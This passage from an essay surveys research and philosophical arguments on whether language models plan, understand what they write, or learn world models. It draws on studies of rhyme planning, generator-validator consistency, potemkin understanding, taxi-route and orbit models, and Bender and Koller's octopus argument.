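Several groups have looked for planning in models that anyone can download. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both in rhymes and in answers to questions. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between cases where a researcher can decode the coming rhyme from a model's internal state and cases where replacing that state changes the rhyme. Only the second kind shows that the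 model uses the information.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which the same representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, they have features for "accountant" that make them write "an" instead of "a" before it, and removing those features changes the output. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large models rarely plan far ahead.

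Model size seems to matter. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models the first line of a couplet and, at the end of that line, multiplied the activity of features for a different rhyme by seven. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed both the final word of the second line and the words leading up to it.

Jacopin ran similar tests on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, two of them also from the Qwen3 family, and didn't find a plan at the line break. Injecting a rhyme feature worked best next to the point where the rhyme was due. In two of seven set-ups, it raised the new word's probability to 0.48 and 0.85. But a model that improvises could respond the same way, because the injected feature directly affects the prediction of the next word. Injecting the feature at the line break made the injected word the first word of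 the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged.

Jacopin's last test, which didn't use a transcoder, replaced a model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin describes the result as a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since the models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method for finding features also favours those that produce a word immediately over those that might represent a plan.

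The studies use different methods, which may explain part of the apparent effect of model size. But if the results hold up, some models plan their rhymes and others don't, even though all of them began with next-token training and output next-token probabilities. We therefore can't use either of those facts to determine whether a given model plans.

### The redescription fallacy

Premise 3 also has a problem, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls the *redescription fallacy*. A critic commits it by arguing that a system lacks some mental capacity because its operations can also be described in simpler, less flattering terms. One could argue in the same way that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a set of hammers hitting strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a set of cells firing. The argument also needs evidence that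 nothing fitting the simpler description could have the capacity.

A deflationary description can sometimes show that a system lacks an ability. The trigram model described earlier uses only the previous two words, so it can't use a pronoun further back to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". This description shows an inability because it specifies a limit on the information the model can use. "Next-token predictor" is equally true of a trigram model and the largest transformer, so it can't explain what either is unable to do.

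Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that the slogan also leaves out facts needed to explain a model's behaviour. They accept that engineers build language models around next-token prediction, but object to reducing a model to that task. They compare this reduction to the gene's-eye view in biology, which describes evolution as competition among genes. A description in terms of genes alone leaves out facts about organisms in much the same way.

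Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a similar argument about the brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting when it is wrong. If the theory is right, learning by prediction can't rule out planning, because people plan. The theory might be wrong, and the essay calls the analogy close but not exact. Still, the comparison makes it hard to defend premise 3 on the training reading without saying what is special about predicting *text*.

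None of this shows that language models reason. An argument that they don't can commit the redescription fallacy and still have a true conclusion.

### A better case for deflation

Murray Shanahan gives a more careful version of the deflationary view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024). Suppose someone asks a model who was the first person to walk on the Moon, and it answers "Neil Armstrong". A person who gave that answer would be trying to tell someone a fact. Shanahan argues that we have really asked the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He adds that a basic model doesn't have beliefs in the full sense, because it can't check its output against the world and revise it. He therefore recommends caution with words such as "knows" and "believes".

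This view is compatible with the rhyme experiments, because a model can prepare to end a line with "rabbit" without intending to tell anyone anything. Shanahan doesn't claim that the computation inside a model is simple, and he allows that a larger system containing the model might deserve a richer description if that system can observe and act.

His strongest reason, though, is that the model lacks contact with the world, and this depends little on the fact that it predicts. A weather forecaster also predicts, but can look out of the window the next day to check the forecast. The argument therefore applies best to a pretrained model running without tools. It is weaker for a system that runs code, reads the error message and tries again, and perhaps for one whose training rewarded correct answers. Calling such a system a predictor doesn't settle whether that sort of contact is enough for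 belief.

The deflationary view also has a practical defence. A Hacker News commenter points out that intensive reward training covers only a small part of the text a model may have to produce, so the original corpus still has a lot of influence. In the same debate, someone looking for the Yiddish word "schmutz" got "schmuck" from a model and thought next-token prediction explained the mistake perfectly. The anecdote is weak evidence about what caused that error, but expecting a model to favour familiar text is still useful and doesn't depend on premise 3.

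### Does good prediction require understanding the source?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of the opposite argument, which starts from the same premise. In Jeffrey Lee Cooper's paraphrase, anything that predicts text well enough must be modelling the reality behind the text. The usual illustration is a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the killer. To predict the name, a model would have to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

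Some evidence suggests that training a model to predict text can give it abilities it wasn't explicitly trained to have. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes a model that Alec Radford trained to predict the next character in customer reviews. The model learned to track whether a review was positive or negative, which helps with prediction because angry and happy reviews continue differently.

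Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be much harder than imitating it. An imitator has to produce text like a person's, while a predictor has to give high probability to what particular people actually wrote. His clearest example uses a hash, a scrambled version of a text that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The page's author started with the texts and computed the hashes, but a model reading from left to right sees each hash first. To predict the text that follows, the model would have to reverse the hash, which the author couldn't do.

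The ability of human writers therefore isn't an upper limit on how good a predictor could be. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes this argument against the view that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the smartest person who wrote it. The argument answers the claim that the training task imposes such a limit. But the hash example also shows how far real models are from ideal ones, because no real model can reverse a secure hash.

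The pseudonymous writer Janus offers a third picture in *Simulators* (2022), describing a pretrained model as a *simulator*, somewhat like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text as *simulacra* that behave according to those laws. A single model can continue a dialogue between a liar and an honest judge, so we shouldn't conclude that the model itself is honest or dishonest. If a character in a story carries out a clever scheme, the model must produce the steps, but the goal may belong only to the character. Janus was writing about pretrained models, and the picture fits an assistant less well after reward training, which may make its behavior more consistent.

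### Ideal and actual predictors

Sutskever's argument is plausible for an ideal predictor with limited memory. It fails without the limit, because a large enough table of prefixes and probabilities would predict perfectly without modeling anyone. A real network has far too few parameters to store such a table, so it has to exploit regularities in the text, though the argument doesn't establish which ones.

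Training also gives little weight to some of the most impressive predictions. Suppose the detective novel has 100,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 3 bits per token, for a total of 300,000 bits. If there are five equally likely suspects, guessing among them adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, to the loss. Solving the crime would reduce the total by those 2.3 bits, while an improvement of 0.0001 bits on every token, perhaps from slightly better punctuation, would reduce it by 10. Knowing the killer might help with other passages too, and easy improvements eventually run out, so further training may still favour the deduction. But a model can have a very good average loss without being able to solve the crime.

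On the star-shaped graphs described earlier, models trained to predict the next token chose an arm at random, although a perfect predictor would have had to find the path. Under a standard assumption, no network of reasonable size can compute the right next-token probabilities for the logical formulas. Predicting "well enough" for Sutskever's argument can therefore require much more than a trained model achieves. A low average loss shows that a model has learned a great deal about text, but we have to test it on plots to find out whether it has learned to follow them.

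## Does generating text show understanding?

Some people judge a language model by what it writes, whatever they think of how it learned. If a chat assistant gives a clear and correct explanation of what a haiku is, it is natural to conclude that it understands haiku. The argument has two premises:

1. The model produced a correct explanation of X.
2. Whoever produces a correct explanation of X understands X.

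Premise 2 holds for people reliably enough that schools depend on it. A pupil who can explain what a haiku is can nearly always pick one out of a list of poems, because people usually find recognising easier than producing. The results on samplers, evaluators and recognisers show that recognising need not be easier for every system, so we have to test whether it is for language models.

### Producing and judging the same answers

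West, Lu and colleagues ran an early test in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). They begin with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman treated the ability to create as necessary for understanding, but Premise 2 requires the converse, that this ability is enough for understanding.

Their hypothesis compares models with people. If a person and a model are equally good at producing answers to a task t, the person should be clearly better at tests of understanding:

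g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g measures how well someone produces answers, u measures understanding, and ε is a fairly large margin.

The first experiment used 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading, summaries and common sense. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers, which crowd workers marked as right or wrong. The models then had to choose the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models did so on seven. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a news article when the other summaries were off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they contained subtle mistakes.

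In the second experiment, the models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. Both models often made mistakes like this, and people did better on the same questions.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model agrees with its own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that approved every answer would agree with itself perfectly, so in some tasks the researchers asked for a deliberately wrong answer. In others, they offered the model's answer as one of two options in random order. Guessing would then give about 50 per cent agreement.

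GPT-4's judgements of its own answers were consistent with those answers 76 per cent of the time on average. Consistency reached 95 per cent on trivia questions but only 52 per cent on a task where the model had to stay in character despite a conflicting instruction. A disagreement doesn't show whether the answer or the judgement was wrong. The inconsistency seems fixable, since training Alpaca-30B, an open model, further on its own consistent answers raised its consistency from 60 to 93 per cent without human labels.

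### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why premise 2 might hold for people and fail for models. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so an examiner can rule them all out with a few good questions.

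They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct one. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. In symbols, if f is an interpretation a person might have, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f*. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets the keystone right but has the wrong interpretation. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades.)

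"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It treated a correct definition as an answer that would show understanding in a person. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked for an example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. They also got about 27 per cent of the questions wrong when they had to say whether something was an example. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

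GPT-4o once explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. This is a good counterexample to premise 2, though in this case the model was better at judging rhymes than at producing them.

A model might represent a concept wrongly but consistently, or it might represent it in conflicting ways. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it. The two answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and about 30 per cent for Claude 3.5, but in under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

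In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself least, in about 18 per cent of cases, while o3-mini did so in 33 per cent. In one example, Claude wrote that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. This answer is correct, but Claude did not accept it as correct when grading it. Since the two tests rank the models so differently, neither seems to measure a general ability to understand concepts.

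Asking for a definition is also an unusually weak test of a language model's understanding. Definitions of "haiku" are common in any large body of text, so a model can learn to repeat one without learning much about poems. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a harder test that also required several correct classifications, but models that passed it were only slightly more reliable on further questions.

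### Facts that models recognise before they can recall them

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these tests on models released in 2026. In the most recent related study, *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on factual questions. They found that the models were better at checking an answer than at giving one, as people usually are.

They first studied how this gap arises, using 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them after each pass through the text. Every model learned to classify proposed answers as right or wrong before it could generate the right answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to generate answers much faster than the ability to check them.

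The researchers then changed some of the facts and continued training. The models switched to giving the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they still accepted the old ones as well as the new.

The tests of commercial models used real facts that people write about more or less often, from share prices to old lottery numbers. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80 per cent of correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of incorrect ones. Making the models reason for longer did not close this gap between producing and checking answers, and the gap was wider in smaller versions of the same models.

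Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from two others. One is the computational gap described earlier, between checking a solution and finding one. The other is an aesthetic gap, where a model may prefer better writing than it can produce, as many people appreciate Shakespeare but can't write like him. The experiments cover only simple facts, so they don't contradict the potemkin results on rhymes and game theory.

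### Are the comparisons fair?

Percentages for producing and judging answers are hard to compare, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the correct score of a basketball game. If we rescale judging so that guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 1, GPT 5.4 gets 0.68 for checking basketball scores and 0.50 for producing them. With the same rescaling, the models in the potemkin study get 0.45 for classifying examples and 0.60 for producing them. Whether models are better at judging or producing therefore still depends on the task.

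As in the formal games, a model can choose an easy output when it writes, but it has to assess whatever it is shown when it judges. This might explain GPT-4's score of 19 per cent on subtly wrong summaries. However, people stayed accurate on the hard options, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference between people and GPT-4.

The comparison between people and models has other weaknesses. For the language tasks, West and colleagues used the answers that people had originally written for each dataset and had other people choose among answers, so they didn't measure whether the same person could do both. They also assumed, without testing, that people can answer questions about their own writing. For images, Midjourney made the pictures and different models judged them, so the results are weak evidence about whether one system can judge what it produces.

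Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can also use it, but they checked this only informally. The assumption is more convincing for recognising examples than for producing them, since many people can explain iambic pentameter but couldn't write a sonnet in it.

The format of a question can also affect how well a model answers it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did much better on one test of reasoning about other people's beliefs when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. With the options present, the models tended to look for the most likely match instead of working out an answer. Models may therefore get some questions wrong because they have trouble with lists of options.

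These objections weaken the estimates of how large the gaps are, but premise 2 still fails as a general rule for models. Models have defined concepts and then misapplied them in ways that would be surprising in a person who gave the same definition. This doesn't show that a model understands nothing it writes about, because if a correct explanation is weak evidence of understanding, one failed question is also weak evidence against it.

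### Taxi routes and an incoherent map

Another test of understanding is whether a model's outputs fit together into a coherent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on real taxi rides. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models never saw a map of Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

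The models' most likely next turn was almost always legal. One model, trained on shortest paths, also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues use a board game to show why legal moves are weak evidence of understanding. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

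They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other. The *compression* score measures how well a model's output fits this rule, and a perfect score is 1. They also forced the models off course by sometimes replacing a turn with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The table shows the results for three kinds of training route. The last column comes from a later study of the same models.

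| Training routes | Compression | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with 10% forced detours | Intersections reliably decoded from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever they could, adding others only when a route required them. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added errors to real routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the true one, so random errors couldn't explain the result.

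### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model by examining its internal activity. They found a pattern for nearly every intersection and could usually use these patterns to work out which intersection a given turn leads to.

To check that the model used these patterns, they changed its internal position from one intersection to another near the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 tests, the model then chose the turn that was right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in 8 per cent of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead.

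On their account, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long routes the signal for the current position becomes weak when the destination is far away. Another intersection's pattern can then dominate and cause an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

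The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, they could decode the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test because the long routes that followed were difficult. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed how test trips were chosen so that poor long-range planning wouldn't be mistaken for a bad map.

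The original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest paths. From the first of these models, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only about an eighth of the intersections and recover less than a quarter of the street connections, so the model that was best at finding shortest routes seems to have had one of the poorest maps. However, Vafa and colleagues had decoded the current intersection for over 90 per cent of examples from all three models, so the two methods don't fully agree.

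### Why the taxi study isn't an instance of the theorem

The taxi study resembles the theorem that generation in the limit doesn't require identification, because in each, a system produces valid strings without settling on a full description of the source. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both.

But the theorem concerns infinite languages, some of which no learner can identify from examples. The taxi routes all have fewer than 100 directions, so there are finitely many. A learner can identify any finite language in the limit by always guessing the set of strings it has seen. The routes can therefore be recovered in principle, and the models' failures are evidence only about what this kind of training produced.

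The standards of success also differ. In the theorem, a generator must eventually stop making mistakes, but it may leave out most of the language. The taxi models still made occasional mistakes. Vafa and colleagues also count a model as having recovered the map only if, after any valid start, it can produce every valid continuation and no others. They prove that a model does this exactly when it allows all and only the legal next tokens at every step, so a model with perfect next-token predictions in this sense would have recovered the map. The taxi study shows how misleading *almost* perfect predictions can be, which is a separate point from the theorem's.

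### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict accurately. They then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. A model that relied on Newton's mechanics should have been easy to adapt to his law of gravity, but the formula they found made no physical sense. They conclude that the model behaves as if it had learned task-specific heuristics that don't carry over to new tasks.

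*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the result depends on how researchers set up the training. With a few simple and general assumptions built in, transformers could learn a correct model of the orbits. Some learned Kepler's description, which fits ellipses to the orbits, rather than Newton's, which calculates forces. Kepler had no correct law of force either, but few people would say he understood nothing about orbits. A test for Newton's law can therefore miss a real but less complete understanding.

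All of these models are small, and each performs a single task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats their successes as proof that transformers can learn the structure of a domain, but not as proof that the largest models learn it or rely on what they have learned. Failures in small models likewise don't prove that the largest models fail.

### Generation that starts with something to say

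Researchers were building text generators long before large language models, and they had a definition of generation that seems closer to understanding. Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale, in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (2000), define it as producing understandable text from information that isn't itself in linguistic form. A system starts with a source of knowledge and a communicative goal, such as telling sailors about tomorrow's wind. It then works in three stages:

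- Document planning selects the information to convey and puts it in order.
- Microplanning divides the information into sentences and chooses words.
- Surface realisation produces grammatical text.

One of their examples is FoG, a program that wrote weather forecasts in English and French from the results of a weather simulation.

This definition handles several hard cases well. A program that replays archived replies to an offer of tea isn't generating, because it has no information to express. The same is true of the toy model that draws a random number and prints "yes please". A person who says those words usually wants tea, but the toy model has nothing that corresponds to wanting it.

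The definition's implications for a chat assistant are less clear. The assistant seems to meet the definition when it turns a table of wind speeds into a forecast, but it doesn't when it summarises a newspaper article, because its input is already text. Yet it performs the same kind of computation both times.

The definition also depends on what it means to have a communicative goal. FoG's goal came from its designers, and we needn't assume that FoG wanted to tell sailors anything. If a goal supplied from outside is enough, a user's request can give a chat assistant one too. But then FoG counts as a generator, and we can't infer that a system understands just because it generates. If the goal has to be the system's own intention, FoG doesn't generate, and a chat assistant does so only if it has intentions.

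### Can a system learn meaning from form?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. By *form* they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. *Meaning* is a relation between these forms and what people intend to communicate with them:

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. These intents are usually about something outside language. A collection of text contains the expressions but not the intents, so in their view it doesn't give a learner enough information to work out the relation.

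Their best-known illustration is about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, but has never seen the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It does well at small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus doesn't know how to help.

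A second example involves code. A system trained on many Java programs, but never on their inputs or outputs, cannot learn what happens when a program runs.

Bender and Koller limit their conclusion to systems trained on form alone. Many current models also learn from images, from running code or from rewards for correct answers, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Bender and Koller accept that a system trained on programs could learn part of their meaning if the programs came with tests specifying what each one should output.

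William Merrill and colleagues made this exception precise in 2021. They proved that a program can reproduce the meanings of a language from statements about which expressions are equal, if each expression has the same value wherever it appears. If values can depend on context, the task can be impossible for any program. Human languages depend heavily on context, but the proof concerns formal languages, so it is unclear how far it applies to English.

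Others reply by questioning the definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that text contains a lot of information about those relations. "Postponed", for example, is easier to explain by relating it to plans and dates than by pointing at something. This reply works less well for words such as "coconut", which most people learn partly by seeing a coconut.

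Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words may refer to things because the model got them from people who use them to refer. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms by relying on people who can tell them apart. If this is right, a model's sentences can be about coconuts even if the model has never encountered one. But the elm example also shows that referring to something takes very little understanding.

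Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment has become harder to use as a test. In 2020 they showed that GPT-2 gave useless advice about the bear, but today's assistants can give sensible advice. Someone could object that an assistant has read about bears and the octopus hadn't, or that the person on the island supplies the meaning when reading the advice. The second objection would apply however good the advice was, so better output can't settle that part of the dispute.

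If the goal in Reiter and Dale's definition must be the system's own communicative intent, then by Bender and Koller's account a system trained only on form doesn't generate text. Bender and Koller's critics could accept the same definition and say that it does. Under this definition, we would have to decide whether a model means anything before we could decide whether it generates text. It would therefore be circular to argue that a model means what it writes because it generates text.
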